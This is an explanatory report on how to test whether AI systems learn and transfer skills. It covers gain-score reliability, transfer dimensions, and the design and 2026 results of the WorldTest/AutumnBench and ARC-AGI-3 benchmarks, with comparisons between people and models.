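| Limit on practice | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Time | A fast machine can fit in thousands more attempts than a person |
| Number of examples | One system may analyse each example for much longer than another |
| Number of actions | A system may do a great deal of planning between actions |
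| Amount of computation | Systems may use it for different numbers of examples, and the limit has no clear equivalent for people |

Limiting examples or actions seems best for comparing people with machines, because it controls how much new information each test-taker can get. The examiners can then report time and computation alongside the score. The comparison still would not be completely fair, but readers could see whether a machine had matched a person by using far more computation.

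Feedback also varies in how much information it gives. A learner who sees the correct answer gets more information than one who is told only "wrong", and a worked solution also shows the method. *Fine-Grained Assessment of Children's Text Comprehension Skills* contrasts help that a teacher adapts to each student with standardised help that the designer arranges in advance. Adapted help aims to get the best performance from each student, while standardised help makes results easier to compare because every student follows the same procedure. For machines, the designer could write a fixed series of hints, specify when the software gives each one, and count how many the system uses.

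Examiners can stop the learning phase after a fixed amount of practice and compare scores, or stop it when each test-taker reaches a set standard and compare how much practice each one needed. They can also let test-takers decide when to stop, but then the result also depends on how well test-takers judge their own progress.

### What learning can mean for a machine

People keep what they learn in their heads, but a machine can store it in several places, so the test designer has to decide which ones to allow.

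A learning phase can include more training, which changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Of the options here, this is the most like lasting human learning, because the change lasts into new sessions. It is also hard to test fairly. Outsiders can't freely retrain many commercial models, so the examiners may have to rely on the developer to use only the permitted material. Ordinary training may also need far more examples than a person would, and a small learning phase might barely change the model's behaviour. Because new training can damage old skills, the examiners should retest some of those afterwards.

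A model can also learn without any change to its weights. The software around it, called the harness, may let it write notes during practice and read them during a later attempt. Examiners can read these notes to check whether they contain general lessons or just copied answers. But a good result may be partly due to the harness. If one harness includes an instruction to record every rule the model discovers and another gives no advice, the test compares two note-taking methods as well as two models. Examiners could give every model the same harness, or they could report each result as the score of a model and its harness together.

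The third option is to keep a record of the practice in the model's context window, so the model can look back at every example during the exam. This is a fair test of whether a system can use new information immediately, but it is weak evidence of whether the system will retain that information. People in the comparison group should get a similar record, or the examiners should remove the record from the model's context before the exam.

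These differences may not appear in the scores. Suppose three copies of one model practise the stone-trapping board game. The developer retrains the first on its practice games, the second writes a page of notes, and the third keeps all its games in context. Each then wins 70 of 100 games. If the examiners start new sessions without the notes or the old games, only the retrained copy is likely to play as well as before. If they give the second copy its notes back, it may recover most of its skill.

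In the Othello test described earlier, the system instead put what it learned into a strategy that it submitted as a separate program. Examiners can keep and rerun this program, but its success doesn't show that the model would retain anything about the board.

Examiners can copy a machine, which they can't do with a person. If one copy takes the pre-test and another goes through the learning phase, the pre-test can't give the learner extra practice. A third copy can take the final exam without the learning phase, which gives a much closer comparison than a different group of people would. This requires access to a fixed version of the model, because if a company updates its model between the two tests, part of the apparent gain may come from the update.

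### Four ways to score learning

Suppose three other systems learn the same board game. The table shows invented figures for how many games out of 100 each would win after different amounts of practice.

| System | No practice | 10 practice games | 50 practice games | 200 practice games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 70 | 76 | 80 |
| D | 10 | 55 | 68 | 70 |
| E | 10 | 15 | 30 | 75 |

C has the best final score, so it is the best choice for someone who only needs a strong player. But it started far ahead and improved by only 20 wins. E has the highest gain score, 65, compared with 60 for D. But D reached 55 wins after just 10 practice games, while E had only 30 wins after 50 practice games. If the standard is 50 wins, D needed at most 10 practice games and E needed more than 50. C met the standard before it started practicing, so this measure can't show how fast C learns.

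A learning curve plots the score after successive amounts of practice, so it shows both how much the score changed and when. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) argues for taking several measurements because two can show only how far someone has moved, not whether the change came early or late or had already started to reverse. With people, each additional test may also act as practice. Examiners can avoid this with a machine by saving a copy at each stage and testing the copies separately.

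One simple way to score learning is to count the examples, actions or hints needed to reach a standard. The ARC-AGI-3 games use a score of this general kind, action efficiency. The result depends on the standard, and luck can affect it. In one of the reading studies, children moved on once they read five of six new nonsense words correctly. A child with an even chance of reading each word correctly would pass that check about one time in nine. Repeated checks give more opportunities to pass by luck, so a longer check is safer. Examiners also need a rule for reporting systems that never reach the standard.

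### How reliable is a gain score?

A gain score can be much less reliable than the two tests behind it. Here, reliability means the share of the differences between test-takers' gains that comes from real differences in learning rather than chance. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, and the chance errors on the two tests are unrelated,

reliability of the gain = (average reliability of the tests − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

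If both tests have a reliability of 0.85, which is fairly good, and their scores correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the gain is (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.50, so half of the variation in gains is due to chance.

Gain scores can be less reliable than the test scores they come from, because subtraction removes much of what the two scores have in common but none of the chance error. If each test has a variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 100 and a reliability of 0.85, error accounts for 15 of that variance. With a correlation of 0.70 between the tests, the gains have a variance of 100 + 100 − (2 × 70) = 60. The two errors add up to 30, half of that variance, so the reliability of the gain is 0.50. If the correlation were 0.80, it would fall to 0.25.

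Some psychologists concluded from calculations like this that researchers should avoid gain scores. Williams and Zimmerman argued in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) that the usual textbook calculations were too pessimistic. When the two tests are equally reliable, gains are least reliable if scores are equally spread out on both. Teaching often changes the spread, for instance because almost everyone starts with little knowledge and some people then learn much more than others. If scores in the example were twice as spread out after the learning phase, with the same reliabilities and correlation, the reliability of the gain would rise from 0.50 to about 0.66.

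Low reliability also doesn't always mean that the tests are bad. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that the reliability of gain scores can be close to zero, or impossible to calculate, when everyone improves by the same amount, even if that amount is large. The scores would then be useless for ranking the test-takers by how much they learned, but they could still show that the teaching worked.

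For a single machine, the more useful figure is how much its gain would vary if the examiners repeated the test. In one version of the earlier board-game example, system B won 65 of 100 games before practice and 70 afterwards. The typical chance error in that gain of 5 is about 7 games, so B may not have learned anything. With 10,000 games on each side of the learning phase, the typical error would be less than one win per 100. A person would keep learning during that many games, but examiners can restore a machine to its saved state after each one. These repetitions only reduce chance error within the same test, and don't show whether a different game would have given the same result.

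Chance can also make the weakest test-takers seem to learn most. Someone who was unlucky on the pre-test will probably score higher next time even without learning anything. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* shows that in the extreme case where pre-test and post-test scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the expected correlation between the pre-test score and the gain is still −0.71. A tester who picks the lowest-scoring systems for extra training should therefore give them a new pre-test and measure their gains from that score.

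### Ceilings and misleading practice scores

If one system improves from 90 wins in 100 games to 99 and another from 30 to 70, their gain scores are 9 and 40, but the first system could have gained at most 10. It may have learned just as much as the second, but a ceiling effect prevents the test from measuring it. A floor effect is the opposite problem, where a test is so hard that beginners score near zero even after learning something useful.

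One common correction is the normalised gain, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. For the systems in the table, this is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50 for C, 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67 for D and 65 ÷ 90 = 0.72 for E. By this measure, C's improvement looks much closer to the others. Navarrete-Ulloa, Giaconi and Contador (*Normal gains*, 2026) show that measurement errors tend to lower the average of individual normalised gains. They recommend also calculating the normalised gain from the group's average scores and treating a large difference between the two results as a warning.

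The correction treats a rise from 90 to 95 as equal to a rise from 0 to 50, since each covers half of the remaining distance to 100, but the two may not take the same amount of learning. A harder exam, such as a series of increasingly strong opponents, would be better because it would leave good players room to improve.

Scores during practice can also be misleading. A student who has just seen a worked solution may copy its steps without understanding them, and a student who practises twenty problems of one kind in a row never has to work out which method to use. Both students' practice scores look good partly because they had help that they won't have in the exam. Practice scores can understate learning too. A system may lose its first ten games because it is deliberately trying odd moves to discover the rules, and then play very well.

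The score for learning should therefore come from a separate exam without hints or feedback, and preferably from a later one as well. Budoff retested after a day and after a month, and only the later retest could show whether his coaching had lasted. Waiting a month doesn't affect a machine if nothing happens to it in the meantime. Examiners could instead clear its context, give it other tasks that add to its notes or change its weights, and then retest it on the original game.

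## How is transfer to a new task tested?

A later exam on the original game shows how much of its skill a system has kept. Examiners need a transfer task to find out whether the skill is useful elsewhere, and they must decide how different the task should be from what the system practised.

In people, transfer becomes harder to find as that difference grows. A National Academies book on learning describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits until he could repeat more than 70, up from about 7. He had learned to group the digits into meaningful chunks, but he could still remember only about seven letters. Fradera (2017), in *No “far transfer”*, similarly concluded from research on chess, music and memory training that each makes people better at what they practise, but not at unrelated skills.

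### Nine ways in which a task can differ

A new task can be near the practised one in some ways and far from it in others, so *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) describes the distance along nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner transfers: the kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of improvement (speed, accuracy or a better approach), and how much the learner has to remember without a prompt. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, the social situation, and the modality, such as speech or writing.

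Suppose someone practises the stone-trapping game alone on a screen for an hour and works out that a piece is in danger when enemies can reach it from both sides. The table shows where three possible transfer tasks fall on the nine dimensions. The first is the same game, except that stones can also be trapped diagonally. The second is a game on a hexagonal board, where players capture a piece by surrounding it completely. In the third, a team plans where to send fire crews so that the fire can't cut them off.

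| Dimension | Diagonal trapping | Hexagonal game | Fire crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill | Known procedure with one change | Strategy for protecting pieces | General principle of keeping a way out |
| Kind of improvement | Fewer mistakes | Quicker good moves | Safer approach to planning |
| Memory demands | Examiners announce the change | Learner must notice that the old strategy helps | Learner must recall the principle with no hint |
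| Field of knowledge | Same game | Another board game | Emergency planning |
| Place | Same room | Another room | Training centre |
| Time since learning | Minutes | A day | A month |
| Purpose | Play | Play | Work |
| Social situation | One opponent | One opponent | A team |
| Modality | Moves on a screen | Moving real pieces | Speech and a map |

If the learner does badly at the fire-crew task, the examiners can't tell whether the principle failed to carry over to a new field, the learner forgot it after a month, or the learner is bad at talking in a group. A series of tasks that each change one or two dimensions would be more informative. Some dimensions also matter little for a machine. A language model works the same whichever room its computer is in, for instance, and a month's wait alone doesn't affect it.

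Barnett and Ceci thought psychologists had argued about far transfer for a century partly because they were comparing studies that were "far" in different ways. They thought it was a mistake to combine those studies into one average effect. They saw substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but believed nobody had tested other important ones.

According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci expected transfer to be most likely when people apply a general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks make similar demands, and when people have little to remember. The article's training met all three conditions. It taught people about attention and memory and had them practise matching names to faces. Afterwards, the trained group was also better at matching names to occupations, while an untrained comparison group was not.

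### Why a comparison without practice is necessary

Suppose a system solves 50 of 100 transfer tasks after a learning phase. It might have solved those 50 anyway, so the examiners also test a copy that skipped the learning phase. If that copy solves 20, the gain from the learning phase is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. The learning phase could have added at most 80 points, so the normalised gain is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. With 100 tasks for each copy, the typical chance error in the gain is about 6 points, so a gain of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

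The comparison can also reveal negative transfer, where practice makes a system worse at the new task. In the earlier board-game example, system B won 18 of 100 games after the rule change. If an unpractised copy of B wins 10 of 100 games under the new rules, the practice helped a little, but if the copy wins 25, the practice did harm, probably because B learned a habit that loses games under the new rules.

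Part of the 30-point gain may come from getting used to the format during practice rather than from learning the game. To check this, a third copy of the system could spend the learning phase on an unrelated game that uses the same software. If that copy then solves 32 transfer tasks, familiarity with the format probably accounts for about 12 of the 30 points, and learning the game for the other 18.

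### Strong systems can seem to learn little

The system in this example, F, can be compared with a hypothetical stronger system, G, that solves 85 of the 100 transfer tasks without practice and 91 with it. G gains 6 points, a fifth of F's gain, but this is 40% of its possible improvement (6 ÷ 15), slightly more than F's 37.5%.

Neither calculation shows which system learns better. If G's training data contained thousands of similar games, the learning phase would contain almost nothing new to it, and its gain would be small even if it could learn new material quickly. Normalising the gain doesn't correct for this. A small gain can also mean that the system learns badly or that the remaining tasks are too hard for it.

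The better remedy is to choose tasks that no system can do well without the learning phase. The examiners could invent new rules, try the tasks on systems that have not had the learning phase, and drop any task that these systems often solve. They should use different systems for this trial than for the real test, because dropping only the tasks that G could already solve would leave G with an unusually hard test.

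Prior knowledge can also increase a gain, because someone who understands a field gets more out of an hour's practice in it. This can be a nuisance, since the gain then reflects knowledge as well as the ability to learn. But one of the main purposes of education is to help people learn later, and some psychologists have built tests to measure how well it does so.

### Preparation for future learning

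Psychologists have usually tested transfer by asking whether people can solve a new problem unaided. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on circles and triangles and found little transfer. In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz (1999) called this kind of test "sequestered problem solving" because the people taking it are isolated like members of a jury. They can't look anything up, ask a colleague, or try an idea and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz accepted that such tests are useful, but argued that they miss much of what people gain from earlier learning. They proposed also testing preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier learning helps someone learn something new.

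*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) describes a study in which fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save the bald eagles in their state. Both groups wrote very poor plans. None of the college students, for instance, mentioned that young eagles can imprint on the people who feed them. But the groups differed greatly when the researchers asked what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. The college students' questions were better, but the study did not test whether asking them led to faster learning, and Schwartz, Bransford and Sears acknowledged that this was only an inference.

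Their later experiments did include the learning. In one, Schwartz and a colleague taught statistics to 15 classes of ninth-graders. On the last day, the students had to compare achievements on different scales, such as high-jump and javelin records. Some had about half an hour to invent their own method, and none of them found one that worked in general. The others learned a correct method from their teacher and practised it.

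All the students then took a test with a similar but harder problem near the end. In half of the copies, an earlier question contained a worked example of the method that this problem required. This created four groups:

| | No worked example in the test | Worked example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented their own method | Low success | About twice the success of the other groups |
| Practised the teacher's method | Low success | Low success |

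Nearly everyone who received the worked example followed it correctly, so attention doesn't explain the difference. The students who had struggled to invent a method apparently understood what the example was for and could use it later. With an ordinary transfer test (the left-hand column), the researchers would have concluded that the half-hour students spent trying and failing to invent a method was no more useful than normal teaching.

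The benefits can last longer than one test. In another experiment that Schwartz and colleagues describe, fifth-graders spent about six hours learning how oxygen circulates in a pond. Some had a computer tutor that corrected them. Others taught a computer character called Betty by drawing diagrams for her, and some of this group could also ask a software coach for advice on teaching and using the reading material. At first, the children who taught Betty had more trouble than the tutored ones. About two months later, all the children had to learn about the nitrogen cycle from written resources without help. Those who had taught Betty with a coach did best, followed by those who had taught her without one.

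Examiners could use the same design with machines by putting one copy of a system through the learning phase, letting another skip it, and giving half of the runs in each condition a short tutorial on the new task. If the practised copy is ahead only when both have read the tutorial, the practice has prepared it to learn, even though an ordinary transfer test would show no gain. The tutorial must be hard enough that an unpractised copy can't get a perfect score just by following it. It is an open question whether machines benefit from this preparation as the schoolchildren did.

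### Measuring transfer over time

A single exam may come too early to detect transfer. Bransford and Schwartz describe studies in which people who knew one text-editing program learned another. The benefit of knowing the first program was much clearer on the second day than on the first. Old habits can interfere at the start.

For this reason, it helps to compare whole learning curves. The table shows invented results for two copies of a system learning the hexagonal game. One copy has already learned the stone-trapping game and the other has not. The figures are wins out of 100 games.

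| Practice games of the hexagonal game | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the trapping game first | 25 | 45 | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Did not | 10 | 20 | 42 | 60 | 70 |

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, have standard measures for such curves. Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone collected several of them in a 2009 survey:

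- **Initial advantage** is the difference before any practice at the new task. Here it is 25 − 10 = 15 wins.
- **Time to threshold** is the amount of practice needed to reach a chosen standard. For 60 wins, it is 50 games with the earlier learning and 100 without.
- **Final level** is the score at which improvement stops. Both copies end at 70, so the earlier learning saved time but did not make the system a better player in the end.

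Whether the copy with earlier practice saved time depends on whether the examiners count that practice. If it needed 200 games to learn the trapping game and 50 more to reach the standard in the new one, it has played 250 games in all, against 100 for the other copy. Taylor and Stone treated time saved on the new game and time saved overall as separate questions. The earlier practice can be left out of the count if the system had to learn the first game anyway, but not if its only purpose was to prepare for the second.

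Other measures apply to a series of tasks. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task, and all three comparisons above measure it. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier task. If the copy won 70 trapping games before it learned the hexagonal game and 63 afterwards, its backward transfer is −7. Retention is the share of the earlier skill that remains, here 63 ÷ 70, or 90%.

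Lifelong Learning Machines, a DARPA programme that started in 2017, measured forward transfer, backward transfer and how well a system maintained its performance. It also compared each system with a specialist trained on a single task. These methods date from a time when most such systems began with little knowledge and improved over thousands of attempts. They still work for a language model, but its broad prior knowledge makes comparison with the unpractised copy more important. Without that comparison, examiners could easily mistake something the model learned in its original training for an initial advantage from practice.

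### WorldTest

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a test for current systems that combines free exploration with a different, scored task. WorldTest is meant to show whether the test-taker has formed a world model, an understanding of how its surroundings work that is useful for many purposes. The paper gives the example of a cook in a familiar kitchen, who can judge how the food in a covered pot is doing, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan several dishes at once.

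The procedure has six steps:

1. The examiners describe the kind of task that will follow. They might say that one rule will change and that the test-taker must report when, but they don't say which rule or at what point.
2. The test-taker explores the original environment. It gets no reward and has no set goal, it can restart the environment as often as it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The software chooses the details of the task and builds a changed version of the environment.
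4. The test-taker uses what it has learned to choose a strategy.
5. It carries out the strategy in the changed environment for a limited number of steps.
6. The software scores what it did.

Exploration carries no reward because a system that practises for points may learn only a routine for winning them, and little about the rest of its environment. The software scores only behaviour and doesn't inspect the test-taker for a world model, so people and very different kinds of machine can take the same test.

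Warrier and colleagues express the change from exploration to examination as

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

The examiners start with a question about how the environment works and turn it into a task that someone who knows the answer can do well. The procedure τ takes the original environment M, with all its rules, and the details of the task ξ, and produces a changed environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. Suppose M is a garden where plants grow when the player waters them, and ξ specifies that from step 30 onwards, water makes them shrink. M′ is then the garden with this change, R gives full marks for reporting step 30, and H might be 60 steps.

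### AutumnBench

AutumnBench is a test of this kind with 43 small worlds made of coloured squares. Most are 16 squares wide and 16 high. Some resemble old video games, others imitate plant growth or sandcastles, and 17 of them involve chance. The test-taker can press four arrow keys, click a square, wait or restart. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- **Masked-frame prediction.** The test-taker watches a sequence of images with parts covered up, and chooses which of six options belongs in the covered part of the last one.
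- **Change detection.** It interacts with a world in which a rule changes at some point, and reports when this happened. A late answer gets partial credit, but one that is clearly too early gets none.
- **Planning.** It has to bring part of the world into a given arrangement and can no longer restart.

All of this is near transfer, because the scored task comes straight after exploration and takes place in the same small world or one with a single changed rule. AutumnBench tests whether a system can use its knowledge of a world in three different ways, but not whether knowledge of one world helps it learn another.

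Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online. Each person attempted five problems of the same type, so that each problem had 20 human attempts. They also tested five language models from 2025 (o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Qwen3), with one attempt per problem. The human reference scored 90.2%. The best model, o3, scored 27.5%, and the weakest, Qwen3, scored 15.7%.

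The human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, not the average. People's results varied a lot, and Warrier and colleagues thought this often reflected effort rather than ability, so they chose the 80th percentile to represent an engaged person. On a problem with no partial credit, this gives people full marks if 5 of the 20 succeed. The 80th-percentile result may also have come from different people on different problems, so perhaps nobody could have scored 90.2% alone. The gap between people and these models appeared in every world, so it is real, but its size depends partly on the choice of percentile.

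Some of the models' points may not come from learning either. Guessing among six options scores 16.7% on average in masked-frame prediction, where the five models scored between 19.5% and 30.2%. With only 43 of these tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 25% could still come from guessing. In planning, a program that acted at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps in about 40% of its attempts, while the five models scored between 14% and 35%. The random program had a generous number of steps, so it isn't necessarily the better planner, but a player that has learned nothing can clearly reach many of the goals. The most useful comparison would be with the same model attempting the scored task without exploring first, which neither the random program nor the other reference program provides.

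The other reference program knew the exact rules of each world but scored below the human reference on all three types of task. It had only simple methods for using the rules and could plan no more than ten moves ahead. A low score on AutumnBench can therefore mean that a system failed to learn the rules or that it learned them but could not apply them. Examiners could tell which by giving another copy of the system a written list of the rules.

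Records of the exploration phase show that people and models also learned differently. People restarted at least once in every world, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43. People also tended to make similar moves before and after a restart, as someone would to test an idea by changing one thing and seeing what it does. On a scale where 1 means the moves were identical, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

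People also spent more of their actions waiting. This is weaker evidence, because the human version of the test ran in real time and counted doing nothing as waiting, while the models had to choose to wait. Still, one of Claude 4 Sonnet's attempts shows why waiting matters. It pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue square move, and concluded that the left key moves the square right and the other three keys move it left. In the test phase, the square moved when nobody had pressed anything. Claude could have discovered this by waiting a few turns while exploring.

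During exploration, people triggered an average of 92.5% of the rules in each world, while the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Four of the five models scored significantly better in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. Poor exploration may have lowered their scores, but Warrier and colleagues note that only an experiment that changes how systems explore could confirm this. The prompt can also affect scores. On 24 of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a version meant to improve it.

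Stronger models have since replaced all five. Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. This 2026 model, which is also no longer among the strongest, scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% in planning but only 19.8% in change detection. In 12 of the worlds, no model had yet scored a point.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) still cites AutumnBench as a test on which the best models fall short of people, but its own experiments use other benchmarks. One of these is DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player asks whether strings it chooses fit a rule, then has to classify new strings. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games using a basic harness and 19 using a harness called Schema, in which the model writes its theory of the rules as a program and the software checks that program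 against everything that has happened so far. With the maximum amount of reasoning, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. Current systems would therefore probably do much better on AutumnBench than the models of 2025, especially with a harness that makes them check their theories, but a new run is needed to measure how far they still fall short of people.

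## What did ARC-AGI-3 show when machines had to learn unfamiliar games?

ARC-AGI-3, another test built from grids of coloured squares, counts every move from the start, whereas AutumnBench lets players explore each world freely before the scored task begins. Chollet and a team at the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 and released it in March 2026. It applies his definition of intelligence by comparing how many moves people and machines need to complete the same unfamiliar games.

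Two earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the test-taker can learn how a game works only by taking actions in it.

### Games without instructions

The test has 135 games. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, each one shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo key, and can also click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82, in which the player has to discover that one key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern in the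 top left corner.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that shows the player what the controls do, and players can sometimes pass it by luck. In one game, a player who acts at random wins the first level about once in 355 attempts, while the designers' usual limit for random wins was one in 10,000. Later levels add rules that the player must combine with earlier ones.

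The early levels therefore work as a learning phase and the later ones as near-transfer tasks. But the test never starts a fresh copy of a system at the last level for comparison, so the scores don't show how much the early levels helped. The test also doesn't measure whether learning one game makes the next one easier.

To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures that pursue goals. The designers also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

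Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation keeps them secret but has to send them to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. It reserves the last 55 for a competition whose entries run offline. The private games mostly use rules that do not appear in the public ones, to limit how much practice on the public games helps.

### From moves to a score

For each level that a system completes, the basic score is

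(human baseline ÷ the system's actions)²

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system loses no points for thinking between moves, however long it takes. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The designers squared the ratio of human to system actions because they thought 50% was too generous for a system that needed twice as many moves as a person.

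Later levels also carry more weight. The first counts once, the second twice, and so on. The invented game below has five levels to keep the arithmetic short.

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 | Did not finish | 0 | 5 | 0 |
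| **Total** | | | | **15** | **4** |

The system scores 4/15, or about 27%, although it finished four of the five levels. Perfect efficiency on those four would have earned it 10/15, or 67%. The total test score is the average over all the games.

A system that finds a shortcut could get an enormous score for one level, so the designers added a cap. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* put the highest possible level score at 1.15, but the formula printed in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.32.

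The choice affects how far fast levels can make up for a slow one. Suppose a system needs 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 16 on the fifth. It scores 90% for the game if level scores are capped at 1.15, and 100% under the printed formula. Under either version, a system can score 100% without matching people on every level.

The foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, because testing a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on one level also scores nothing on the later ones. If a system in the invented game needed 60 actions on the third level and 10 on each of the others, it would score 81% without this rule and 20% with it. The rule can therefore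 greatly lower the score of a system that takes a long time to understand a game and then plays it well.

### What the human baseline means

The foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. There, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with about ten people for each game. They saw each game only once and, like the machines, got no instructions. A game qualified only if at least two people completed all its levels, and the developers revised games that failed.

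The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by design, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games reached the end. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

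Some people may have failed because they gave up early. They had about 20 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Participants earned an extra $5 for each game they solved, so leaving a hard game for an easier one could make sense. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but a more determined group might still have done better.

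At first, the human baseline for each level was the number of actions that the second-best player needed. The foundation found that a very efficient run could depend on luck. In at least one level, a player who made the wrong choice early could no longer finish in the fewest possible actions. The foundation therefore changed the baseline to the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

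Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions. The old baseline would be 14 actions, but the new one is 20, because the foundation now uses the slower of the two middle results when the number of finishers is even. A system that needs 20 actions would have scored 49% under the old baseline and now scores 100%.

The baseline excludes the six of the ten people who didn't finish the level. If the foundation ranked them below the finishers, the median would fall among people who never completed it. To score 100%, a system must match the third-best of the ten, a higher standard than "median" suggests. The standard probably also rises during a game, because weaker players drop out. In the game sp80, only 2 of 12 people completed the last level, so the baseline there depends on those two.

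In *momom2's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer accused the foundation of choosing measures that guarantee people a high score and hide any performance above the human level. The first complaint is fair for the headline figure, since the human baseline counts as 100% however many people fail. The second is true of the total score, but anyone can still directly compare how many actions people and machines took.

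### From below 1% to the top of the scale

When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows some of the foundation's later results on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |

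Two early models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize examined replays of 160 of their runs from the spring to see why they did so badly. The models often noticed what a key did but not how it helped them to win. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout.

One of Opus 4.7's runs failed in the same way as system B in the invented board game. Opus completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did no harm. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. ARC Prize concluded that early progress can be a poor sign of understanding, which is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

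By September, GPT-6 Astra was learning much more effectively. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes Astra kept during play, a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In a separate trial, where it could also run its own code, Astra played a maze game called tu93. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict how patrols would move. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

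With the harness that keeps its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after the machines could complete the games.

Astra learned from less experience than people did, but it still used a lot of computation. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, not counting bonuses. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't count computation between moves.

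Other models have since joined it at the top. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, all in November. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the harness that keeps the model's reasoning.

Many weaker models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A system that can work out a rule from examples chosen for it evidently can't always find the rules of a game by exploring it.

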